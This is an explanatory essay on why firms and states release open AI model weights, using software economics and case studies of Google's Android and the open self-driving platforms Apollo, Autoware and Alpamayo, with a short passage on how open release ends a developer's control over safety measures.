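# Giving away AI model weights as a business and state strategy, and what it means for safety

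## What is released, and what its owner can gain

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China have all published open-weight large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Other developers keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the owner's service, where the owner can monitor use, change the model or end access. Some governments, including China's, encourage developers to publish weights.

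It is strange to publish an expensive asset. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, puts Meta's capital spending on AI at a reported $60 billion to $65 billion, yet Meta let other firms download its Llama models and, within limits, use them commercially without a fee. Economists and programmers worked out most of the explanations for this before the models existed, to account for personal computers, web browsers and free operating systems. These explanations apply fairly well to AI, with some gaps.

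### What a download lets people do

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every next word or part of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a finished model in this way is called inference. It requires the weights, chips with enough memory to run the model, and a fairly short program that lays out the layers. Anyone who has these can run the model without the company that trained it, which may not know the copy exists.

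The economist Hal Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, describes information goods as costly to produce the first time and nearly free to copy. A file of model weights fits that description, but running the model costs money for every answer because each one uses chip time and electricity.

Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of examples, such as a law firm's old contracts, to adapt the weights to a new task. The resulting derivative model usually costs a small fraction of what the original did. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't require the weights, so people can also do it to closed models, even if the owner's terms forbid it.

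Customers use a closed model through an app or by having software send queries through an application programming interface (API). Some owners let customers fine-tune the model through the API, but the altered weights stay on the owner's machines. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can run an open-weight model outside the developer's app or API, adapt it, and keep their own data where it is. They can also go on using the same version for as long as they like, which customers of a closed service can't count on.

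Few firms publish their full training data or the details of how they built a model, so people who download the weights can change the model but can't remake it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, sets a stricter standard for open-source AI. It asks that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, which requires the code and information about the training data as well as the weights. Companies often call open-weight models "open source" anyway, which critics cited by Foster call "open washing". The projects that share more tend to come from universities, governments and groups with social aims.

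A licence sets out what a downloader may legally do. The usual permissive licences are MIT and Apache 2.0, both written for software. Either lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, charge for it, and build it into a closed product, without paying the publisher or publishing the changes. Users must pass on the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they changed, and it grants a licence to the contributors' patents. The MIT licence does not mention patents.

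Many publishers have written narrower terms. Alibaba's licence for Qwen1.5, released in February 2024, made the model free only to firms with fewer than 100 million users and barred them from training other language models on its outputs. Google released Gemma the same month under a licence that also covered any model trained on Gemma's outputs. Foster notes that an owner can enforce such terms only after someone has broken them, which makes a licence a fairly weak contract.

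### Cheapening what goes with the product

Two products are complements when people buy them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, fill hotel rooms there, and the hotels can then charge more. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky used this idea to explain corporate open source in his 2002 blog post *Strategy Letter V*. He wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditise a product is to fill its market with interchangeable sellers until the price falls to about cost.

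Spolsky's best example is Microsoft, which refused to sell IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system. Hundreds of firms cloned the IBM PC, computers became cheap, and nearly all of them needed Microsoft's software. IBM later spent millions on open-source programs. Spolsky argues that it did so because it was turning into a consulting company, and business software was a complement to consulting.

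Lerner and Tirole (2002) write in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that a firm gains by releasing its own code if the release raises its profit in a complementary business by more than the profit it would have made by selling the code.

The arithmetic goes back to Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to brass makers. In Varian's retelling, each seller ignores how its high price hurts the other's sales, so the two together charge more than a single owner of both metals would. In an AI version of this example, an AI service replaces the brass and needs one unit of a model and one unit of computing. Demand is Q = 100 − (m + c), where m is the price of the model and c is the price of computing, and neither costs anything to supply.

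The computing seller earns c × (100 − m − c), which is greatest when its price, c, is (100 − m)/2. Likewise, the model seller earns the most when its price, m, is (100 − c)/2. Both conditions hold only when m and c are each 33.3. Users then pay a combined price of 66.7 per unit and buy 33.3 units, and each seller earns about 1,111.

Now someone publishes an equally good model for free, so the model seller can no longer charge. The computing seller raises its price to 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500, about 1,389 more than before. It would therefore pay up to about 1,389 to train such a model itself or fund someone else to do it. Users also gain, because the total price falls from 66.7 to 50, while the model seller loses its 1,111.

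All of this depends on there being only one seller of computing. The table also has rows with two sellers, each of which decides how much capacity to offer. With many sellers, competition pushes the price of computing down to its cost, which is zero here.

| Computing sellers | Model | Model price | Computing price | Units sold | Each computing seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | sold by a monopolist | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
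| One | free | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Two | sold by a monopolist | 40 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Two | free | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 |
| Many | sold by a monopolist | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Many | free | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With two sellers, the free model is worth about 711 to each, even if only one of them paid for it. Lerner and Tirole expect this free-riding to keep corporate subsidies for open source small unless the beneficiaries form a consortium. With many sellers, none has a motive to pay, because they earn nothing whether the model is expensive or free. The whole benefit goes to users.

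Spolsky thought Sun Microsystems had made this mistake. Sun sold computers, so giving away software made sense. But it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on anybody's machine and so turned hardware, including Sun's own, into a commodity. A firm that commoditises both its software and its hardware can charge only commodity prices.

A company that sells computing gains from releasing a free model when somebody else would otherwise charge for one. If the company already owned the only good model and the only computing, it would gain nothing, since it would charge 50 for the pair either way. The free model must also stay as good as the paid one. If the paid one pulls ahead, the company must spend again to catch up, and this has happened often among the most capable models.

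Lerner and Tirole think a company is most tempted to open a product when it is too small to compete commercially or is lagging the leader and about to drop out, because it would give up few sales. The leader then has to compete with a free product. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) adds that opening a model can be a way to cut costs or to enter markets where buyers care most about price.

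A company can also undercut a leader to defend itself. Spolsky reads Netscape's release of its browser code as an attempt to stop Microsoft from owning web browsing outright, which would have let Microsoft raise the cost of browsing through the price of Windows. He admits that this reading is shaky, and that Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with what its programmers wanted.

### Becoming the default

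Making a product free does not by itself make it interchangeable with a rival. Sun's free office software made little headway against Microsoft Office, and Spolsky admits to not using a browser that had every feature he wanted because a keyboard shortcut worked differently. The switching cost is what a user gives up in money, work or quality to move to a rival, and it can be far larger than the purchase price. Varian cites a study in which the total cost of installing a large business-software system was eleven times the price of the software. A supplier whose customers face such costs can charge them more later, so it makes sense to attract them with a low price at the start.

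A product's popularity can also make it more attractive to buyers. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the standard model of this effect. A buyer will pay r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer alone and v(y) is the extra value that comes from an expected y other users. If two products are otherwise the same, the one that people expect to have more users can charge more, by exactly the difference in v. The same starting point can therefore lead to several outcomes, and a seller can come to dominate because buyers expect it to.

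Other users can make a product more valuable directly, as with telephones, or indirectly, as when a popular computer attracts more software. For AI models the benefit is mostly indirect. A model doesn't improve just because more people download it, but a widely used one attracts tools, tutorials, engineers who know how it behaves, and derivatives already adapted to particular jobs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models.

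A de facto standard is a product that becomes the common default through use, without a law or a standards body behind it. Varian lists the usual tactics in a fight to become one: low early prices, alliances with makers of complements, talk that convinces people you are winning, and a commitment to low future prices. Releasing free weights can combine most of these tactics. When Microsoft launched Internet Explorer, it promised that the browser would always be free, to reassure people who feared being trapped. A permissive licence is a firmer promise, because nobody can start charging for a file that users already hold under it, but it covers only that file, and the next version can be closed.

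A firm can gain from setting a standard even if it ends up sharing it. Varian, drawing on an earlier book with Carl Shapiro, calculates a firm's value as its share of the industry multiplied by the industry's total value. A firm with 90 per cent of a market worth 10 gets 9, while one with 30 per cent of a market worth 50 gets 15. Whether opening pays therefore depends on how much it enlarges the market and what share the firm can keep. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility with rivals, while those with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, and either preference can be against the general interest. This is consistent with laggards opening their models while leaders keep theirs closed.

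Whether open weights lock anybody in is less clear. Xu and colleagues describe how a company learns where a model fails and which instructions work, and not all of that know-how transfers to a rival model. Published tools and settings do transfer, which makes leaving easier. Xu and colleagues formally model how open a developer should be, given these two effects. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source groups argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. If they are right, a publisher cannot count on captive customers as a 1990s software company could, and needs another way to make money from its model's popularity.

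### Keeping part of the system

The sponsor of a technology must share the returns to get people to adopt it, but must also keep enough of them to pay for the work. *How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) studied this problem at Apple, IBM and Sun. Bill Joy, Sun's chief scientist, had a research budget of over a billion dollars a year and said, "I can't just throw it all on the street."

West found companies settling on two kinds of compromise. One was to release only part of the software with full rights, as Apple did with the lowest layers of its Mac operating system. The other was to publish all the source code but restrict its use. Sun did this with Java, requiring royalties for commercial redistribution and a compatibility test.

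AI companies have done both. OpenAI opened parts in August 2025, when it released its smaller gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 and kept its flagship closed. Qwen1.5 and Gemma, with their user caps and output rules, were partly open in West's sense. Either way the sponsor keeps a control point, a piece of the system that others need and only the sponsor provides or governs, such as an app store, a licence or a chip. In the worked example the control point was the computing. Foster sees a similar one in the optimised infrastructure of the large cloud companies, which can host anyone's open models and still help those companies retain customers.

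Some developers release weights for reasons other than profit. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese laboratories value openness as a way to gain credibility among their peers abroad. A publicly funded institute in the United Arab Emirates made the Falcon models, and an academic collaboration made BLOOM, a multilingual model, for the sake of open science. Foster uses the phrase "strategic market openness" for any case where someone gives away a valuable component because doing so serves another of their goals, commercial or not.

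### What cannot be undone

West called a vendor's decision to disclose technology an irrevocable waiver of its ability to profit from that technology. A company that releases weights also permanently gives up control over the copies, and that is the core of the safety objection. A company that runs a closed model can watch the queries, refuse some of them, ban an account, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies that other people hold. It can post a corrected version, but nobody has to switch, and the old file still works. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has a full picture even of how widely an open model has spread. Filters that screen queries are part of the company's service, so people who download the model can run it without them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is contained in the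 weights, but further fine-tuning can remove it. Businesses that build on a free model like that nobody can take it away, but nobody can take it away from someone who means harm either. A release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, is a separate and disputed question.

Owners rarely state their motives, and the doubts about Netscape are a reason not to assume that every outcome was planned. It is more useful to ask three questions about each case, whether the product is a phone system, a car's software or a language model. Did the owner give away everything, an older or smaller version, or the right to use it under certain conditions? Which control point did it keep, and could a rival supply the same piece? Did widespread use produce a standard that others build on, or influence over the people and countries that adopted it, or only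 a large number of downloads?

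## Android: open code under Google's control

Android is the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. Google publishes the source code of each version and charges nothing for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has compared his company's Llama models to Android. Lawsuits in the United States and Europe have put many of Google's slides, contracts and executives' testimony on the record, so its motives are clearer than Netscape's.

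### Why Google gave it away

Google bought Android's original developer in 2005. At the time, Google earned most of its money from its search engine, which people used mainly on desktop computers. The European Commission says in *Antitrust* (2018), its announcement of a fine against Google, that Google foresaw the move to phones and wanted people to keep using its search engine after they switched.

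Slides from August 2005 show that Google's managers also wanted to "disrupt the closed and proprietary nature of the two dominant industry players", meaning Microsoft and Symbian, whose system ran many phones at the time. The slides became public in a copyright suit brought by Oracle, which had acquired Java when it bought Sun Microsystems. According to MacSurfer's *Eric Schmidt talks Android, search revenue in Oracle-Google IP trial*, Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive when it bought Android, testified in 2012 that the main reason to have something like Android was that people would search more and Google would earn more. He added that Google had been "quite concerned" about Microsoft.

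The owner of a phone's operating system can choose which search engine comes with it, so a hostile owner could have cut Google off from its users. By 2010 Google's executives described Apple as that threat. Fortune (2010) reported that Vic Gundotra, a Google vice president, told developers that Google had faced "a draconian future where one man, one phone, one carrier was the future". Gundotra was quoting Android's creator, Andy Rubin. The iPhone did not exist when Google bought Android, so the threat from Apple explains the project in 2010 better than it explains the purchase.

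In the earlier worked example, a free model paid off for a company that was the only seller of computing. Google was close to that position in search, with more than 90 per cent of the market in most European countries. In 2016 testimony reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume 2* (2020), Schmidt agreed he had told investors that Android users searched twice as much as others. Google shared the resulting revenue only with the phone's network operator, and Schmidt had called Android "hugely profitable" on the basis of that revenue alone. When Oracle's lawyer asked what "hugely" meant, he said he had been trying to promote the platform.

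Schmidt's answers don't show how much Google would have earned without Android. Google Search is also the default on Apple's phones, under an agreement that gives Apple a share of the revenue. Some Android users' searches would have reached Google anyway, but Google would have had to pay for them. Android also protected Google against a rival that might raise that price or refuse to deal.

### How the alliance spread it

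On 5 November 2007 Google and 33 other companies announced the Open Handset Alliance, a group formed to develop and promote Android. It included phone makers such as Samsung, LG, HTC and Motorola, network operators such as T-Mobile and China Mobile, and chip makers Qualcomm, Intel and Nvidia. The Open Handset Alliance's *Industry Leaders Announce Open Platform for Mobile Devices* (2007) gives the members' reasons. Qualcomm wanted phones that worked well on its chips, and the software company Wind River expected Linux-based phones to become much cheaper to build. Nearly every member sold something else that would benefit from a free operating system.

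The first Android phone followed in October 2008. By September 2012, according to Google (2012), the alliance had more than 85 members, people had over 500 million compatible devices, and Google's store held 675,000 apps. Rubin called the growth a "virtuous cycle" in which apps attract buyers and buyers attract developers. By 2018 about 80 per cent of the world's smart mobile devices ran Android.

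### From free code to binding contracts

The 2007 announcement promised manufacturers and operators the freedom to customise Android. Rubin (2011) wrote in *I think I'm having a Gene Amdahl moment* that all the founding members had also agreed that year not to "fragment" it, meaning they would not sell versions so different that an app written for one would fail on another. Google's control over Android grew out of that condition and several others.

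Google releases the base code under the permissive Apache licence, so manufacturers can sell phones that run it, or an altered version called a fork, without asking permission. But Google chooses when to publish the code. In 2011 it held back the code of Honeycomb, a version for tablets, while its engineers adapted the new features for phones. Rubin called this a temporary delay and said Google would release source code "when it is ready".

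The published code covers only the basic functions of a phone. It leaves out Google's own apps, including the Play Store, and the proprietary interfaces that other companies' apps use to reach Google's services. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) records that the technical gap between these interfaces and the public code widened throughout the years in dispute, which began in 2011. Apps that relied on the interfaces did not work properly on phones without them, and fixing the faults was expensive. Google could therefore make the free code less useful on its own without changing the licence.

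To get the Play Store, a manufacturer had to sign a distribution agreement and install a bundle of other Google apps, including Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. Few could refuse, because more than 90 per cent of the apps that people downloaded on Android devices came from the Play Store. Manufacturers told the Commission that the store was a "must-have", partly because users could not lawfully install it themselves.

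Before signing that agreement, a manufacturer had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, which required every Android-based device it sold to meet Google's compatibility rules, including devices without Google apps. A company that wanted the Play Store on its main phones therefore could not sell even one model that ran an unapproved fork. Sun had put its compatibility test into Java's licence, but Google kept Android's licence permissive and made compatibility a condition of getting the app store.

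Google also gave some manufacturers and network operators a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no rival search engine on any device in an agreed range. For example, if Google paid a manufacturer €2 for each of 10 million phones, the manufacturer would lose all €20 million by installing a rival's search engine on 1 million of them. The rival would have to pay at least €20 for each of those phones to make up the loss. According to the Commission, this need to make up the whole loss was why a rival could not compete for even part of a manufacturer's range.

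### Acer and Aliyun

Acer, a Taiwanese computer maker, planned to launch a phone running Alibaba's Aliyun operating system in Shanghai on 13 September 2012, but cancelled the event at short notice. Alibaba said Google had told Acer it would end its Android cooperation and other technology licensing if the phone ran Aliyun, as Perez reported in the *South China Morning Post*. About 90 per cent of Acer's phones ran Android.

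Google said members of the alliance had promised not to ship incompatible versions of Android, though they were free to join competing systems. Acer could therefore sell phones that ran Microsoft's software, but not phones that ran an incompatible system built from Android's code. Much of the dispute was over whether Aliyun was such a system. In *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure (Updated)*, published by Alibaba's news site Alizila, an Alibaba spokesman said Aliyun was a different system that could run some Android apps. Rubin replied that it contained the Android runtime, the component that runs apps, and was "apparently derived from Android".

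The Apache licence would have allowed Alibaba to use the code either way. A commentator wrote in MarTech's *Google* that nobody needs a licence from Google to use open-source Android, and guessed that Acer feared losing its place in the alliance and early access to new code. The European case later showed that manufacturers in the alliance could lose the Play Store as well.

Rubin defended the policy the next day with an example in which apps can tell a phone to sleep for a number of milliseconds, but one manufacturer's software reads the number as seconds. The phone sleeps a thousand times too long, Google Maps barely works, and users blame Android and leave, and developers follow. This kind of incompatibility is a real problem, but the example does not explain why a manufacturer should be unable to sell a separate phone without Google's apps or the Android name.

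Amazon ran into the same rule when it wanted other companies to make devices running Fire OS, its own Android fork. Six of the largest manufacturers refused, telling Amazon that making them would clearly breach their agreements with Google.

### The European case

On 18 July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using Android to protect its dominance in search. It found that Google had more than 95 per cent of the market outside China for mobile operating systems that manufacturers can license. It left Apple out of that market because Apple does not license its system. The Commission objected to the contracts Google had added to Android, not to open source itself.

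The European Commission compared Android phones, which came with Google search, with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, as evidence that pre-installing apps affects what people use. In 2016 people made more than 95 per cent of their searches on Android devices through Google, but under 25 per cent on Windows phones. The gap is very large, though it probably exaggerates the effect, because people who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most. The judges agreed that users tend to stay with what is already installed, and that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained their behaviour.

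Google replied that Android had created "more choice for everyone, not less" (Agence Europe), and it appealed. In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld most of the decision. It annulled the finding on revenue sharing because the Commission had made errors in its assessment and had denied Google a hearing on evidence added late in the case. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026, and no further appeal is possible (Horne, 2026, *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine*).

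| Google's practice | Commission, 2018 | General Court, 2022 | Court of Justice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Store available only with Search and Chrome | illegal | upheld | upheld |
| No sales of devices on unapproved forks | illegal | upheld | upheld |
| Revenue share in return for excluding rival search apps | illegal | annulled | remains annulled |
| Fine | €4.34 billion | €4.125 billion | €4.125 billion |

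A company that publishes model weights could also use several of Google's arguments. Google said that openness kept Android under competitive pressure because anyone could fork it if its quality fell. The General Court did not accept this, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Google Android*. Google also said that it needed the restrictions to stop others from profiting unfairly from its work. The judges answered that this risk came with its decision to disclose the code. They accepted that Google could set rules against fragmentation for devices that carried its own apps, but not for a manufacturer's other devices.

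The rulings do not settle whether Fire OS or Aliyun would have succeeded under fairer terms. Google argued that manufacturers would have avoided forks anyway because forks lacked its proprietary interfaces, and the General Court accepted that Fire OS might have failed partly for other reasons. The judges considered that the Commission did not have to reconstruct what would have happened, because it had shown that the agreements denied rival systems access to the largest manufacturers.

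### What changed for phone makers

The decision required Google to let manufacturers sell devices based on forks, though Google could still set reasonable rules for devices that carried its apps. Google also separated Search and Chrome from the Play Store bundle. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Appendix C* (2025) describes the resulting contracts in Britain, where manufacturers use the agreement Google wrote for Europe.

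A manufacturer that wants to use the Android name must still commit to compatibility. It can then license the Play Store and other Google apps for a fee per device, and Search and Chrome separately for free. If it places Search and Chrome prominently on the home screen, Google pays it for each device. Five manufacturers that together accounted for about 75 per cent of British Android smartphones in 2024 all earned back at least their fees, and received further money under revenue-sharing agreements.

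Manufacturers can now leave Google's apps off some of their phones, and some rules that used to cover a manufacturer's whole range now apply to each device separately. But for the five largest manufacturers, the most profitable choice was close to what the old contracts had required. The British authority concluded that these payments make it harder for a rival mobile platform to enter the market.

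Google has extended the system to AI. Manufacturers can license its Gemini assistant under the same app agreement, and Samsung receives financial benefits for promoting it. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, the Commission decided on 16 July 2026 how Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI services. The European Commission (2026) says the law entitles these services to the same access as Google's own.

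### Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei was the world's second-largest smartphone maker in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a list of firms that American companies need a licence to supply with certain technology. Google then stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use Android's published code, but its Mate 30, launched that September, came without the Play Store or Google's other apps. Phones Huawei had already sold kept them.

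The US government could cut Huawei off from the Play Store because Google had kept part of Android proprietary. No government could recall the open code that Huawei had already downloaded. Losing the store hurt Huawei mostly abroad, where buyers expected it. The store was not available in China, so buyers there gave up little, and Huawei's sales at home initially rose. The later fall in its sales is harder to attribute, because in 2020 the US government also cut off its supply of advanced chips.

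Huawei responded by expanding its own app store and, in August 2019, announcing a replacement operating system, HarmonyOS. Early phone versions still relied on Android code and ran Android apps. Huawei gave the base code to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organisation, which publishes it as OpenHarmony for other companies to use. Huawei keeps its own store and services on top, much as Google does with Android. HarmonyOS Next, released in October 2024, dropped the Android code and no longer ran Android apps, so developers had to write new versions of their apps.

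HarmonyOS is widely used in China but on few phones elsewhere. The cut-off therefore worked best where people depended on Google's services, and it gave Huawei and the Chinese government a strong reason to end that dependence. A government that threatened to withdraw a closed AI service would face the same trade-off, but a model that people had already downloaded would keep running.

### A narrower openness since 2025

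Google has recently tightened its hold on Android while keeping the Apache licence. In March 2025 it moved all development onto private branches. Outsiders could previously follow work on some parts of the system as it happened, but now they see the code only after a release. When Google published Android 16 that June, it left out the device-specific code for its Pixel phones. Independent developers had used that code to build and test their own versions of Android. In January 2026 Google said it would publish source code twice a year instead of four times.

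In August 2025 Google also announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on certified Android devices, including apps from outside the Play Store. The rule was to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google said the aim was to stop fraud and malware. After developers and users objected, it promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps at their own risk. Devices without Google's certification are exempt, but Google can impose the rule on certified devices even though Android's code is openly licensed.

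### Google's controls and model weights

Google's hold over Android depended on manufacturers wanting the Play Store. Amazon did not need it for its own tablets, so it could use the code as it liked. Someone who downloads a model in order to misuse it is in much the same position, because that person wants nothing further from the publisher. A control that earns money from business customers may therefore do little for safety. Google kept six main controls:

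- Google decides when to release each new version and does the work in private. A publisher of weights has the same choice with every new model.
- Google owns the Play Store and the interfaces that many apps need. A model works without its publisher's services, so the publisher must find something else that users can't easily replace, such as computing or a popular app.
- Google lets manufacturers use the Android name only if they meet its compatibility rules. AI companies can protect a name too, but a derivative model works equally well under another one.
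- Google made manufacturers take Search and Chrome to get the Play Store. An AI company can bundle in this way only if it has another product that its users need.
- Google barred its partners from selling unapproved forks until the Commission ordered it to stop. A restrictive model licence can forbid some derivatives, but it has no app store behind it to make people comply.
- Google pays manufacturers to feature Search and Chrome. An AI company could pay phone makers or cloud providers to make its model the default, whether or not the weights are open.

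## Open self-driving software: Apollo, Autoware and Alpamayo

Google controlled Android mainly through an app store that phone makers needed. Companies and universities have since tried to make an open driving system the common base for cars, but they have had no comparable app store because few people choose a car for its third-party apps.

### What a driving system contains

Self-driving software repeats a cycle many times a second. It estimates the car's position, often by matching sensor readings to a detailed map. Perception software finds the vehicles, people and lane markings nearby, prediction software estimates where they will be in a few seconds, and planning software chooses a path. Control software then steers and brakes to follow it. Engineers also need recorded driving to train these parts, and a simulator to test them in dangerous situations that are rare on real roads. Many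 newer systems replace most of this chain with one neural network that turns camera images into a path.

*Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the US road-safety regulator's definitions of the levels of automation. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4 the system needs no driver, but only in permitted areas and conditions.

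### Baidu Apollo

Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced Apollo in April 2017 and promised to open its code for perceiving obstacles, planning paths and controlling the vehicle, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Baidu is going to open source its self-driving technology* (2017). It published the code under Apache 2.0 in July. Qi Lu, Baidu's chief operating officer, told developers that Apollo was the Android of its industry, but "more open and more powerful", according to Yicai Global's *Baidu's Self-Driving Car Platform Apollo Will Be Open to Developers* (2017).

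Baidu's advertising business was declining at the time, and the company was turning to AI. It trailed Tesla and Google's Waymo in self-driving, which fits Lerner and Tirole's description of a laggard that opens its product. In June, Fortune (2017) noted that Baidu had not explained how Apollo would make money, though it planned to add cloud data services, much as Google had with Android. Baidu also supplied Apollo's detailed maps, and in September it announced a 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) fund to invest in 100 self-driving projects over three years.

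Apollo attracted partners quickly. It had more than 50 at its July 2017 launch, according to Robohub's *Baidu's self-driving tech plans revealed* (2017), and 118 when the BMW Group joined a year later, by BMW's count. In November 2017 China's science ministry endorsed Baidu's platform as a national "open innovation platform" for AI. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance*, companies with this status gain access to regional projects and public data, and in return the government expects easier coordination of standards.

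Products came more slowly. Baidu had aimed to introduce full autonomy on highways and city streets by 2020. The bus maker King Long built a driverless minibus with Baidu, mostly for parks and other enclosed sites. *Cars and speakers* (2017) reported that JAC and another Chinese carmaker planned self-driving models for 2019, but no mass-market driverless car followed.

Baidu turned to running its own robotaxi service, Apollo Go. In August 2022 the service began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, and by November 2025 it had given more than 17 million rides. Baidu still published new versions of the open code, but it kept its fleet's data and its robotaxis' complete system private. The open platform brought Baidu partners and official backing, while its taxi business depends on what it kept private.

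### Autoware

Shinpei Kato and colleagues at Nagoya University in Japan released Autoware in 2015 so that researchers could turn an ordinary car with added sensors into a self-driving one. It runs on the Robot Operating System, free software that passes messages between a robot's parts. Kato also founded a company, TIER IV, to develop Autoware commercially. In December 2018 TIER IV, the automotive software firm Apex.AI and the engineering group Linaro set up the non-profit Autoware Foundation to look after the code.

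Autoware is licensed under Apache 2.0 and covers every step from locating the car to controlling it. Because a foundation runs the project, no company can hold back a release as Google did with Android Honeycomb. TIER IV does much of the development and earns money from vehicles, engineering work and cloud tools.

Companies have built real products on Autoware, but on a small scale. The Japanese government approved TIER IV's system for Level 4 driving at a logistics site in 2023 and on a low-speed bus route in the city of Shiojiri in 2024. The truck and bus maker Isuzu invested 6 billion yen in TIER IV in 2024 to develop driverless buses. Buses suit an open system fairly well because a fixed route needs only one map and limited testing.

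### Nvidia Alpamayo

Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, launched Alpamayo in January 2026 with a model, a simulator and a collection of recorded driving (Nvidia, 2026). The model, Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion weights. It takes in video from several cameras and the car's recent movements, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, or about 89 metres at 50 km/h.

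Nvidia intends carmakers to train the published model further on their own recordings and then distil it into a smaller model for DRIVE AGX Thor, its in-car computer, rather than run the published model itself in a car.

At first Nvidia allowed only research use of Alpamayo. In August 2026 it released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and put the whole family under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation. Unlike the early Qwen and Gemma licences, this licence places no limits on the use of outputs, so it allows the distillation that Nvidia recommends.

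Nvidia was much less open with its data. According to its *LLM Info* (2026), the company trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of private driving video. The public dataset has about 1,700 hours, or 1.5 per cent as much. The dataset's licence allows only internal development of driving systems that use Nvidia technology, forbids redistribution, and expires 12 months after the first download.

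The weights' licence doesn't require Nvidia chips, but the model's documentation, Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists tests on only one chip, Nvidia's H100. Developers who prefer another chip have to test the model on it themselves.

Outsiders may have gained as much from the data and the simulator as from the weights. In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI published a driving model along with its code, data sources and training method. *Learning to Drive in a Day* describes the model as about 150 times smaller than Alpamayo 1 and trainable in under a day on eight H100s. It outscored both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in Nvidia's simulator. About 1,650 of its 1,800 hours of training data came from Nvidia's public dataset. KE:SAI also trained it on about seven hours of scenes from the simulator, which may have helped its score. Nvidia loses little when such a rival does well, because the rival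 trained on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia uses the name Alpamayo for two products. The Alpamayo Open Platform contains the models, tools and data. The Alpamayo Stack is the complete driving software for a car, and it runs on Hyperion, Nvidia's standard design for a car's computers and sensors. Nvidia calls only the Platform "open".

| Part | Apollo | Autoware | Alpamayo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | open code | open code | open weights for a cloud model; closed in-car software |
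| Maps | Baidu's service | users make their own in an open format | not an input to the model |
| Simulator | basic tools open, larger service in Baidu's cloud | open | open |
| Driving data | samples open, fleet data private | users collect most of their own | 1,700 hours on narrow terms, the rest private |
| Main income | robotaxi rides, software for carmakers | TIER IV's vehicles and services | chips, car computers, in-car software |

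### What carmakers chose

Nine years after Apollo's launch, no open driving system has a share of cars close to Android's share of phones. BMW, one of Apollo's best-known partners, chose the Chinese supplier Momenta in 2025 to help develop driver assistance for its new electric cars in China. Momenta's software is closed. Baidu sold its own closed driver-assistance system to Jiyue, its joint venture with the carmaker Geely, but Jiyue collapsed in December 2024.

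Alpamayo had more than 600,000 downloads by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, who directs Nvidia's self-driving research, has said that downloads should not count as production use. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first production car with Nvidia's full software, including Alpamayo's reasoning, and Electrek reported that the car would launch in the US that quarter. By August, Nvidia expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, so any CLA delivered with Nvidia's software before then probably did not include those models.

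The agreements announced in October 2026 were mostly for the closed Stack. Mercedes-Benz extended its use of the Stack, and the ride-hailing company Bolt chose it for at least 25,000 robotaxis made by Lucid. Volvo Cars is adopting Hyperion and Alpamayo, and Volkswagen's van division showed a self-driving van on Hyperion. Potter noted in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these projects was yet a full commercial service on public roads. Einride, a freight company, comes closest to the open platform's purpose because it uses Alpamayo to train and validate its own driving software.

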